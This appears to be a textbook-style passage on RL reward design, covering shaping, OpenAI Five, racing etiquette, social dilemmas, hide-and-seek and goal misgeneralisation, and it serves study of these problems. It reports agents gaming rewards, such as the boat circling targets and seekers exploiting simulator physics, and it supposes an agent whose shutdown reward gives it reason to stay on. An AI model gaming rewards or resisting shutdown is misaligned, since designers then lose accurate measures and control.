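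Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward. They proposed giving each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and rewarding a move from *s* to *s*′ with

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole course of play *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, … the discounted extra reward is

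[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(*s*₁) and the second contains −γΦ(*s*₁), which cancel. The same happens between every pair of neighbours, and after *n* steps the sum has collapsed to

γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as play goes on. This leaves −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, so shaping doesn't change which policy is best. If γ equals 1, the same result holds only if the game eventually ends and the potential is zero at the end.

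In the bicycle example, the repair could assign potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four positions and 9 to the goal. A goal potential of 9 does no harm here because every course of play ends at the goal and gets the same credit. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now loses 4, so going forward and back loses 2, as it did without shaping. The direct route earns 106, which is 97 plus the 9 points of potential that any route to the goal gains.

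*Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, the only changes to the reward guaranteed to keep the same policies optimal are potential-based shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive constant. Any other change may make a worse policy optimal.

The theorem compares policies, but training may stop well short of the best one, so two potentials with the same optimum can still leave a learner with different policies. In a game with several players, the argument applies to each player separately. If everyone else's strategy is held fixed, shaping shifts the value of all of a player's options equally, so an equilibrium remains an equilibrium. But when a game has several equilibria, shaping may influence which one self-play reaches, and a designer who only meant to speed up learning could accidentally determine which convention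 the agents adopt.

Designers can usually tell whether an added reward only guides the agent or gives it a new objective by checking whether the agent loses that reward when it undoes its progress or finishes. Potential-based reward is subtracted in both cases. If the agent can keep the reward and earn it again, the designers have added an objective, and the agent will have to trade it off against the original one wherever the two conflict.

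### OpenAI Five's price list

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes each defend a base and try to destroy the other's. A match lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 decisions for each hero. OpenAI Five learned it by self-play and beat the world champions in April 2019. Its designers wanted it to win, but they trained it on much more than winning. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, print the full list of rewards, from which these are taken:

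| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks, one of the enemy's important buildings | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Losing the courier that delivers items | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | That hero |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per unit | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |
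| Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | That hero |

OpenAI Five's reward function lists things that human players "generally agree to be good". Team members wrote the list at the start of the project, based on their own familiarity with the game, and changed it little afterwards. OpenAI Five therefore started with human opinions about the value of gold, buildings and staying alive, whereas AlphaZero had to discover the value of a bishop.

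A single line of such a list is easy to misread. The −0.6 for killing an enemy only reduces the total reward for a kill, which also brings a great deal of gold and experience, but read alone it looks like a rule against violence. The weights also imply trade-offs that nobody may have considered directly, such as one death cancelling the reward from 167 units of gold.

Berner and colleagues modelled the reward list loosely on potential-based shaping and state that that method's guarantee does not apply. It does not apply because a hero keeps the reward for gold after spending or losing the gold, and a team that destroys a barracks keeps the reward for it even after losing the match. The reward for changes in a hero's health is closer to a potential, since the hero loses it when hurt and regains it by healing.

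Three adjustments changed what these numbers meant in training. The first dealt with time. Heroes grow so powerful that the late game produces far more reward than the early game, and learning would otherwise concentrate on it. OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

0.6^(*T*/10 min)

where *T* is the time since the match began. At minute 40 the factor is 0.6⁴ = 0.1296, so a barracks earns 6 × 0.1296 ≈ 0.78. The list appears to value a barracks above victory, but by then it is worth less than a sixth of a win.

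The discount factor, however, makes a distant win count for less. OpenAI used a horizon of 60 seconds early in training and later extended it to 840. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a reward ten minutes away counts for about 3.6% of its value, so the reward of 5 for winning counts for 0.18. At 840 seconds it counts for 2.4. An agent with a short horizon therefore learns almost entirely from the shaping rewards, even in the middle of a match. Lengthening the horizon of an already skilled agent made it win more often.

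The second adjustment subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's own. Gathering gold then earns a net reward only if a team gathers it faster than its opponents, which removes much of the incentive to gather it forever.

The third adjustment, which OpenAI called team spirit, decides how far heroes share. If hero *i* earns ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

*r*ᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

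Suppose one hero earns 1 and its four teammates earn nothing, so ρ̄ = 0.2. At τ = 0.3, the earner receives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06. At τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. The total is 1 in both cases, so τ changes only how the reward is distributed.

How reward is shared within a team can determine whether self-sacrifice is rewarded. If a hero loses 1 point of reward by dying and a teammate gains 2 as a result, the average across the five heroes is 0.2. With a weight of τ on that average, the hero who dies receives −(1 − τ) + 0.2τ, which is positive only when τ exceeds about 0.83. OpenAI started τ at 0.3, because heroes learn basic skills faster when the reward reflects their own actions, and raised it to 1 over the course of training. The finished agent's apparent loyalty follows from OpenAI's choice of τ, and nothing in the training extends it beyond the four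 teammates, which run the same network.

### How much did the price list matter?

In a small experiment, OpenAI rewarded the agent only for the final result, with a horizon of one hour. The agent learned far more slowly, but it reached a rating of 155 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a hand-written program about 100. It played the opening less effectively than the agent with shaping, but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end. So the intermediate rewards chosen by designers were not necessary for competent play. It is unknown whether the win-only agent would have reached championship level or the same style, because the experiment stopped far below 254, the rating of the version that beat the champions.

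Berner and colleagues think the shaped reward probably influenced how the agent played. They also found, by luck, a more direct sign that the reward did not fully match the goal of winning. While debugging, a member of the OpenAI team set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero, and the altered agent played slightly better, winning about 55% of its games against the original. Its shaped reward was about the same as before, which they believe is why training had not produced the improvement.

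OpenAI added the penalty for being in the wrong lane because the agents had developed a habit of moving as a group of five along one of the map's three lanes. This brought high rewards at first but left the resources in the other two lanes uncollected. The designers assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalized them for leaving. A later experiment suggested that the penalty had made little difference, so the agents may not have needed the view of good strategy that the designers had written into the reward.

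OpenAI Five used data from human games in only one place. It bought items according to fixed scripts, and during training OpenAI varied these scripts by deleting some items and inserting others that people usually buy for the same hero. This prepared the agent for opponents with unfamiliar equipment. The scripts also controlled the order in which heroes acquired abilities and how the courier moved. They are another human contribution, and they affected play without going through the reward function.

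### Writing manners into a reward

Everything on OpenAI's list was supposed to help the team win. A harder test is a norm that limits how an agent may win. Racing drivers, for example, must not ram opponents off the track, even to gain a place, and stewards judge who was at fault.

Wurman, Barrett and colleagues at Sony (2022) tried to write this etiquette into a reward in *Outracing Champion Gran Turismo Drivers with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, learned to race in a realistic driving game without imitating human drivers. It trained against the game's built-in drivers as well as earlier agents, so this was not pure self-play. The basic reward was for progress along the track, with a bonus for overtaking and penalties for leaving the course, hitting walls and letting the tyres slip. For etiquette, the team added a penalty for any collision and further penalties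 for collisions that a steward would probably condemn, such as rear-ending another car.

A penalty for every collision, regardless of fault, is easy to compute, but it differs from the norm that race stewards enforce. A driver penalized for being hit has a reason to stay clear of reckless opponents and give up positions that the rules entitle it to keep. A penalty only for collisions that are the agent's fault would match the norm better, but someone must write a formula for fault, and the agent will learn to drive just inside whatever the formula allows. Sony combined the two penalties for its racing agent and had to find a balance between timid and aggressive driving.

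Sony tested the agent against some of the world's best Gran Turismo players in 2021. In July it beat them in individual time trials, but a team of four human drivers defeated four copies of it by 86 points to 70. Sony's researchers then enlarged the network, improved the range of training opponents and adjusted some of the rewards. In October the agents won the rematch by 104 to 52. These scores show that an agent penalized for bad conduct in training can still beat champions. They are weaker evidence about its conduct, because points depend on finishing position.

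GIGAFLOW applies the same idea to ordinary traffic. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained one driving policy for 1.6 billion kilometres in simulation, with copies of it controlling all the road users. Training used no recordings of human drivers. The reward function rewarded reaching destinations and penalised collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, poor lane position and uncomfortable acceleration. The weights on these terms varied between simulated drivers, and each driver could observe its own. The policy therefore learned a range of driving styles, from cautious to pushy, and had to cope with all of them in other cars.

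The finished policy outperformed earlier systems on three established driving benchmarks, including tests built from recordings of human drivers. In simulation it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, and its behaviour scored as realistic when compared with human driving. Much of what people consider decent driving apparently follows from trying to arrive without crashing on a road shared with others who have similar aims.

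The result depends on how well the reward terms fit the norm. A simulator can detect collisions and running a red light, and each driver has an interest in avoiding a crash because it hurts both parties. Training on many reward weightings leaves the people who use the policy to decide how cautious it should be. The reward also doesn't specify local conventions, which may be why a little recorded human driving helped so much in the later driving study.

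### When the reward goes up and the goal does not

Specification gaming means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. In the classic case, a boat race, the designers wanted the boat to complete laps quickly. They rewarded it for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing a lap. As in the bicycle example, the boat could earn the reward for progress repeatedly because it lost none of that reward when it circled back.

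*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how small such a mistake can be, using an example with three states. The agent earns 0 in the common state, −1 in the means state and a large reward *M* in the end state. In the common and means states, it can either stay or try to move on. Moving on from the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε. Moving on from the means state always leads to the end state, which always leads back to the common state, where the agent usually has to wait a long time again.

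An agent that always moves on spends its time in the three states in the proportions 1 : ε : ε. Its average reward per step is therefore

ε(*M* − 1)/(1 + 2ε)

If *M* = 100 and ε = 0.01, the average reward is about 0.97 per step. If the designers assign the means a reward of 5 instead of its true −1, because they know it leads somewhere good, an agent that stays there collects 5 at every step. An agent that keeps moving on averages only (0.01 × 5 + 0.01 × 100)/1.02 ≈ 1.03, so training favours staying. Under the true reward, the agent that stays earns −1 per step forever, the worst possible result. With these numbers, any reward for the means above about 0.99, less than 1% of the reward for the end, has this effect.

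Their theorem makes this general for the three-state example. Write *r* for the true reward and *V* for the value of each state, meaning how much better than average the agent can expect to do from there on. A mistaken reward *r̂* confuses means with ends to degree β if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

(1 − β)*r* + β*V*

For any positive lower bound on β, every policy that is optimal for *r̂* earns an average true reward of −1 if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough.

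Klassen points out that the value an agent would estimate for a state under the true reward makes an ideal potential in the shaping theorem, because it leaves the learner almost nothing to work out. Marklund and colleagues show that mixing the same quantity directly into the reward can ruin the outcome. In both cases the designers correctly know which situations are promising. Rewarding the agent for reaching a better situation and penalizing it for falling back does no harm, but rewarding it for being in a good situation can do great harm.

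The theorem covers only this example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version for later work. They identify two features that make an environment vulnerable: the agent can seldom revisit the states people really want, and it can linger in promising states that are worth little in themselves. In one of their hypothetical cases, designers want an agent to shut down. If it is rewarded for each step towards shutting down, it has a reason to stay on and keep taking steps.

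A Dota 2 team can win a match only once, but gold is always available, so an agent could keep collecting gold instead of winning. OpenAI Five won anyway. Subtracting the enemy's reward, decaying rewards over time and facing an opponent that punishes delay probably all helped. A boat with no rival has nothing to stop it circling. Competitive self-play may therefore protect against flaws in a reward, but only for goals that an opponent has an interest in frustrating. For example, no opponent punishes a driver for bad etiquette unless somebody builds that into the game.

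### Would a richer reward solve the problem?

These rewards may have been too crude. KataGo's score term and the collision penalties in Gran Turismo Sophy and GIGAFLOW support this explanation. In each case, designers noticed that the reward omitted something they wanted, found a way to measure it, and got more of it.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) independently varied three properties that might make a reward "richer", using 600 training runs across five custom environments. They reported 31.2% less gaming of the reward when it agreed closely with the true objective, and 18.7% less when it arrived frequently instead of rarely. More complex reward functions produced 9.4% more gaming, which they attribute to complex rewards having more openings for exploitation.

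The direction of these effects is plausible, but their sizes are uncertain. The environments were built for the purpose, the paper misattributes some of the work it cites, and most of the labels in its larger survey of 15,247 episodes came from the detectors it was evaluating. Three experts labeled 2,156 of those episodes by hand and found gaming in 21.3%, but this figure comes from a chosen set of environments, some of them designed to provoke gaming.

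If the pattern holds, adding terms to a reward helps when they bring it closer to what people want, but having more terms is itself a small disadvantage. Frequent reward has both benefits and drawbacks, for the reason Marklund and colleagues give. The easiest way to make reward frequent is to reward the means to a goal, as the boat's targets did.

Adding terms also means setting more relative weights. A reward with two terms has one, and OpenAI's list, with 21 entries, has 20. If one is wrong, a minor term can outweigh the main one. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot footballer whose designers want it to score goals and also reward it for getting the ball. The robot can touch the ball many times for every goal it might score, so the small rewards add up to more than the large one. If a touch earns 0.1 and a goal earns 5, an agent that can touch the ball more than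 50 times in the time it would take to score gets more reward by never shooting. The slides suggest balancing the two rewards carefully but describe this as tricky in practice.

Shihab and colleagues cite a strict standard from Skalse and colleagues, under which a stand-in reward is unhackable if increasing its expected total can never decrease the expected total of the true reward. Potential-based shaping meets this standard when the original reward is correct, because it shifts every policy's total equally. KataGo's utility fails it if the true reward is winning alone, since the program gives up some chance of winning to gain points. But Wu wanted the points, so for him winning alone was the inaccurate reward. The definition assumes a true reward that somebody could in principle write down, and nobody has written one down for a norm like sporting conduct.

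Some designers therefore leave the reward formula to another process. They reward a measure of fairness, let a search program adjust the weights, or learn the reward from people's judgements. Asking a language model to write the formula does not remove the difficulty. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) found that an extremely detailed description of the desired reward often produced a reward function no better aligned than one produced without a description.

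Designers can count wins in Dota 2, and OpenAI used that count to discover that an agent with the same shaped reward could be a better player. Sony could count championship points but had no comparable count of sportsmanship. When the reward is the only measure of what designers want, a gap between the reward and what they want won't show up in any number they track, so someone has to watch what the agent does.

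## How does the simulated world shape the way agents treat one another?

Sony wrote racing manners into its agent's reward as penalties for collisions. But agents also learn to attack, help or share in simulated worlds where the reward has no term for any of these. How they treat one another then depends on which behavior earns more reward in that world. Designers influence this whenever they decide how much food there is, how long a beaten rival stays away, or which objects the agents can move.

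How agents treat one another also depends on whether they share a network. In strict self-play, a single network controls every player, but in most of the experiments below, each player has its own network and learns from its own reward. Players in the same game can then settle into different roles, and one can live off the work of others.

### Greed and fear

A social dilemma is a game in which each player has a reason to do something that leaves everyone worse off if they all do it. Researchers call that choice defecting and the alternative cooperating. The table gives one player's payoffs in three classic dilemmas, from *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023).

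| Outcome | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (*R*) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Only the other player defects (*S*) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Only this player defects (*T*) | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Both defect (*P*) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) call a game a social dilemma if it meets two conditions. First, mutual cooperation is better for a player than mutual defection (*R* > *P*), cooperating alone (*R* > *S*), or taking turns exploiting each other (2*R* > *T* + *S*). Second, players are tempted to defect, either by greed, because exploiting a cooperator is better than cooperating with one (*T* > *R*), or by fear, because mutual defection is better than being exploited (*P* > *S*). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both temptations, the Volunteer's Dilemma has only greed, and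 the Stag Hunt has only fear.

Cooperating takes a single choice in a payoff table, but in a world with space and time, a player has to learn how to cooperate or how to attack, and one may be harder than the other. Leibo's team at DeepMind built two games of this kind, which they called sequential social dilemmas, each with two players that learned separately.

### Apples and wolves

In Gathering, the players collect apples worth 1 point each, and an apple grows back after a set delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice drops out of the game for a set time. Firing brings no direct reward or penalty, so a player's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself for a while.

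After 40 million steps of training, players fired more often in worlds where apples returned slowly and where a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples grew back faster than one player could pick them, the players did not learn to attack. A longer removal rewards the attacker more, which a designer might not foresee when lengthening it to make attacks a serious matter.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance earns a reward, which is larger if both are there. Raising the bonus for a joint capture produced more joint captures. So did widening the distance, though part of that increase may be automatic, because wolves can be further apart and still have a capture count as joint. Some wolves cooperated by meeting first and then hunting together, and others by finding the prey and waiting for their partner.

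Leibo and colleagues also varied the size of the players' neural networks. Larger networks made players more aggressive in Gathering, where hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and more cooperative in Wolfpack, where hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. In both games the more capable learner did more of whatever was difficult and well rewarded, so capability by itself did not favour cooperation or conflict.

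Patience had a less expected effect. Suppose two players face the same dilemma indefinitely, and each cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout earns *R*/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and defecting now earns *T* + γ*P*/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

γ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

which is 1/2 for the Prisoner's Dilemma in the table. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) similarly finds that self-interested learners can come to cooperate when they value the future over short-term temptation. In Gathering and Wolfpack, however, players with a higher γ defected more. Tagging a rival in Gathering takes time now and brings extra apples later, so a patient player has more reason to do it.

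A high γ doesn't guarantee cooperation in the simple game either. The selfish agents that Tennant and colleagues trained used a γ of 0.9 and could observe both players' previous moves, so they could have used the strategy above, but they still ended up defecting against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes how two such learners can reach high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection, depending on γ and how fast they learn.

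### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, reported in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), used strict self-play. The same network controlled one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Players with separate networks learned in the same stages but needed more games. At each step, the hiders received a reward of +1 if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and no player received a reward.

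At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build forts out of boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But by 380 million games, the seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and riding the box to the fort. The hiders responded by locking every spare box before they built.

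The reward led seekers to look for a way into the fort, but they could ride a box there only because the simulator let players push themselves along without touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. OpenAI wrote that there were strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

Baker's team ran several variants, which help to separate the two influences.

| Variant | Hiders' reward | World | What the hiders learned |
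|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | Staying hidden | Random walls, 3–9 boxes, ramps | To build forts and lock away ramps and boxes |
| One hider, one seeker, no walls | Staying hidden | No walls | To run away and use boxes as movable shields |
| Food added | Staying hidden, and eating while hidden | Food in the centre | To build forts around the food |
| Food protection | Keeping seekers from eating | Open area, food in the centre, seven long boxes | To push the seekers into a corner and wall them in |

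The first two rows have the same reward, but the simpler world produced two stages of strategy instead of six. The last row changes both the reward and the world. There, two hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers couldn't move, and a third brought a box to close the trap. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. The reward gave the hiders a reason to confine their opponents and included no penalty for doing so, and the rule that froze the seekers gave them the chance.

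Part of the simulated physics acted as a social rule, because only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. A fort therefore belonged to its builders, and seekers could not unlock it. Learning took far longer when each player had its own lock instead of a team lock. The players themselves had no disposition to respect property, just as AlphaZero has no disposition to avoid cheating.

The team reward explains the cooperation among hiders, since each of them lost whenever a teammate was visible. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes during the preparation phase than a lone hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. The team reward did not require agents to stay in the play area, so the designers added a penalty of 10 for leaving an area 18 metres square. Without the penalty, according to the technology publisher Packt, hiders in rare cases took a box and kept running away with it.

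### Guilt and envy as reward terms

Each team in hide-and-seek gained exactly what the other lost. In other games, researchers have tried adding a term to the reward that makes each agent's reward depend on how the others are doing. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed one from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, who had used it to model people. In groups of five separately learning agents, agent *i* received

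*u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) · Σ max(*e*ⱼ − *e*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) · Σ max(*e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ, 0)

Here *r*ᵢ is the agent's ordinary reward, *N* is the number of agents, and the sums run over the other agents *j*. Each *e* is a running total of an agent's rewards that gives older rewards less weight. The first sum penalises the agent for having a lower total than others, which the researchers compare to envy, and the second penalises it for having a higher total, which they compare to guilt.

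The strongest results came with an envy weight of α = 5 and a guilt weight of β = 0.05. Suppose one agent has a running total of 10 and the other four have 0. At every step, guilt reduces the leader's reward by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, while envy reduces each of the others' rewards by 5/4 × 10 = 12.5. Agents could also fire a beam that took 50 from another agent's reward and 1 from the shooter's, so an envious agent gains more by hitting the leader than it loses.

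Guilt and envy helped in different games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted aquifer. Ordinary agents failed at this, but in groups of only guilty agents, two consistently did the cleaning and the group earned far more. Envy didn't help, because fining someone does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers. One envious agent among the five could preserve the apples by fining those who took too many, although the fines wasted a huge amount of the group's earnings.

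The guilt and envy terms seem to work largely through their timing. Overpicking brings an immediate reward and does its damage later, while guilt or envy adds a penalty at the moment of the offence. When the researchers delayed that penalty, its benefit disappeared. Guilt also left agents open to exploitation and worked only when most of the group had it.

These agents could see everyone's running total of rewards, which people and competing companies' machines usually cannot. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) had each agent learn a model of its own reward and use it to estimate others' rewards from what it saw them do. In their version of Cleanup, inequity-averse agents using these estimates produced more than agents that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much. The method works best when everyone likes the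 same things. Such an agent would misjudge the cook who dislikes onions, because it estimates what it would have earned in the cook's place.

Mohamed and colleagues also found that the most productive groups often left one agent with almost nothing, because someone had to clean the river. In another game, players must take a penalty to pull a lever that lets others out of a room. When the researchers added a record of who had been ahead in earlier rounds, the agents shared the job of pulling the lever. Without the record, the same agents always did it.

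### Moral theories as rewards

Tennant's team replaced the game's payoff with rewards based on moral philosophy and had pairs of separate learners play 10,000 rounds. In the formulas below, *r* is the agent's payoff and *r*′ is its partner's. The middle columns give the moral reward for each choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the partner always defects, calculated from the payoff table above.

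| Agent | Reward in each round | Cooperate | Defect | Result against a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | *r* | 1 | 2 | Both defect |
| Utilitarian | *r* + *r*′ | 5 | 4 | Exploited in every run |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting after the partner cooperated, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | Exploited in every run |
| Virtue (equality) | 1 − \|*r* − *r*′\|/(*r* + *r*′) | 0.4 | 1 | Both defect |
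| Virtue (kindness) | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | 5 | 0 | Exploited in every run |
| Virtue (mixed) | Half equality, half kindness scaled to 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Exploited in every run |

The utilitarian agent is exploited because of how its reward is defined, not because it failed to learn. Its reward depends only on the two players' total, which rises each time it cooperates with a defector, since it loses 1 and its partner gains 2. The deontological agent's result is odder. Its norm permits defecting against a defector, and its reward is the same either way, so its constant cooperation may come from how the program breaks ties.

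Valuing equality protects an agent against defectors because mutual defection leaves both players with equal outcomes. For the same reason, two equality agents ended up defecting against each other in half the runs. Equality agents also exploited the more cooperative moral agents in 15–20% of runs, though this became less common with longer training. The other four moral agents always cooperated when paired with one another.

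Changing the payoffs made the selfish agent more cooperative without any moral reward. With the four cooperative types as partners, it never reached mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but did so in over 40% of runs in the Volunteer's Dilemma and over 55% in the Stag Hunt. In mixed populations, certain types of moral agent also steered selfish agents towards cooperation, according to *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024).

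### Selfish learners that cooperate

Recent work has also produced cooperation without building concern for others into the reward. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses self-play in a game where a donor can give up some reward to give a partner a larger one. Agents trained with a standard method end up defecting. Agents that also learn to assign one another reputations cooperate at a high rate, including when the donor loses 0.3 and the recipient gains only 0.5.

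In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to cooperate in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma by varying their partners. Two agents learned separately. Each played half its games against the other and half against fixed strategies chosen at random, and had to work out from the moves which kind of partner it faced. The pair learned to cooperate, but both agents learned to defect when the researchers removed the fixed strategies or told each agent who its partner was.

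Weis and colleagues argue that agents learn to cooperate by extorting one another. Training with varied partners teaches an agent to adapt to whoever it meets. A partner can then extort it by behaving so that the agent does best by cooperating while the partner keeps the larger share. When two agents capable of extortion meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and eventually both cooperate. The researchers tested these steps separately. A new agent trained against a frozen adaptive one learned to extort it, and two extorting agents moved towards cooperation when they trained together, although with one of the two learning algorithms some pairs later returned to defection.

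Partway through training, these agents mostly defected against fixed partners that did not play something like tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move. In this game, defecting against a partner who always cooperates earns 2 points a round, compared with 1 for cooperating, so an agent that finds the best response will defect against that partner. This suggests the agents had not learned to care about their partners, since they would then presumably treat a harmless one well.

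Varied training made the cooking agent from Jha's team considerate, because being considerate nearly always helped in its kitchens. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, many of the varied partners were worth exploiting, so the agents learned to find out which ones.

### When helping stops paying

Hughes's team tested their agents in a simpler setting, modelled on experiments in which a person decides how much money to give a stranger. Two players sit in separate rooms, and one can press a button that sends its uneaten apples to the other. Agents rewarded only for apples never pressed it, but guilty agents did, even though this could only reduce the number of apples they ate. Envious agents, given a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, pressed it even though they gained no apples.

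The guilty agents gave apples away and had fewer themselves, but this reduced the penalty from the guilt term in their reward. Hughes and colleagues had therefore built in a preference about other agents' outcomes, which is useful if designers can define it correctly. The test doesn't show that an agent can learn such a preference from cooperation that happened to be rewarded.

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) trained a single learner with a simulated caregiver, not through self-play, and then removed the reward for good behaviour. On a small grid, the caregiver gave the learner a reward of 0.4 for reaching a green square, while each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045. The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes. The learner kept learning, now only from the movement penalty, and soon stopped going to the square.

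In a second experiment, the learner likewise learned to help another player by clearing its path, then unlearned this once the caregiver had gone. The other player followed a script, and a boulder that only the learner could move blocked the way to its goal. The caregiver rewarded the learner when that player reached the goal.

Some learners also had a second network, trained to predict the caregiver's rewards. Their total reward was

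environment's reward + *p* · caregiver's reward + (1 − *p*) · predicted reward

where *p* is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. These learners kept helping in new layouts. In the navigation task, learners that had trained with one obstacle also adapted to five, and did about as well as learners the caregiver was still rewarding. The second network needed enough examples, however. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on a twelfth of the data, its predicted rewards kept rising after the caregiver left while the learner reached the goal less often, and some learners went round in loops.

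The helping lasted because a reward inside the agent still reinforced it. The ordinary learner stopped helping only because it kept learning. An agent with frozen parameters would keep its habits, at least in familiar situations, and might go on helping where help brings no reward. The caregiver experiment can't show whether such a habit would extend to strangers or persist when helping requires a real sacrifice. A more direct test would be to train agents to cooperate in Cleanup without a guilt term, freeze their parameters, and then let them feed a stranger when doing so leaves them worse off.

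## How do the training tasks and opponents decide which goal is learned?

The learner that Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained stopped helping because nothing rewarded help any more. An agent can also go wrong when its reward was correct throughout training, if it learned to pursue something else that happened to earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes such an agent as keeping its abilities in a new situation but using them for a goal its designers did not intend. The agent then scores badly even though its reward was written well. This differs from specification gaming, where the reward itself is badly written, as it was for the boat that scored well by circling its targets.

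Training cannot rule out the wrong goal, because it scores a policy only on the situations it contains. Let *R* be the intended goal and *R*′ some other goal, and suppose that on every training level, every policy that is best for *R*′ is also best for *R*. An agent that pursues *R*′ perfectly then earns the maximum score under *R*, so training doesn't correct it. More practice doesn't help, just as more self-play doesn't teach an agent which side of the road people drive on. Shah and colleagues explain that which goal the agent learns depends on chance, such as the random starting parameters, and on the network's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to find some solutions more easily than others. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation concerns behaviour and doesn't require the network to contain anything like a desire.

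### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on thousands of them and has to learn general skills.

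In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on this game and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and going right had always earned the same reward.

An agent that only runs right will still hit some coins by accident. When *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, the 59% might have been taken as evidence that the agent had half learned the right goal.

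Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further. The reward function stayed the same. The varied levels helped because an agent that ignored the coin lost reward on them.

Even "go right" is a guess at what the agent had learned, because "go to the wall at the end" would explain the same behaviour. To tell the two apart, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. It ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the system that predicts future reward and guides the policy's training, gave its highest values just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. So the policy had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, both in place of the coin.

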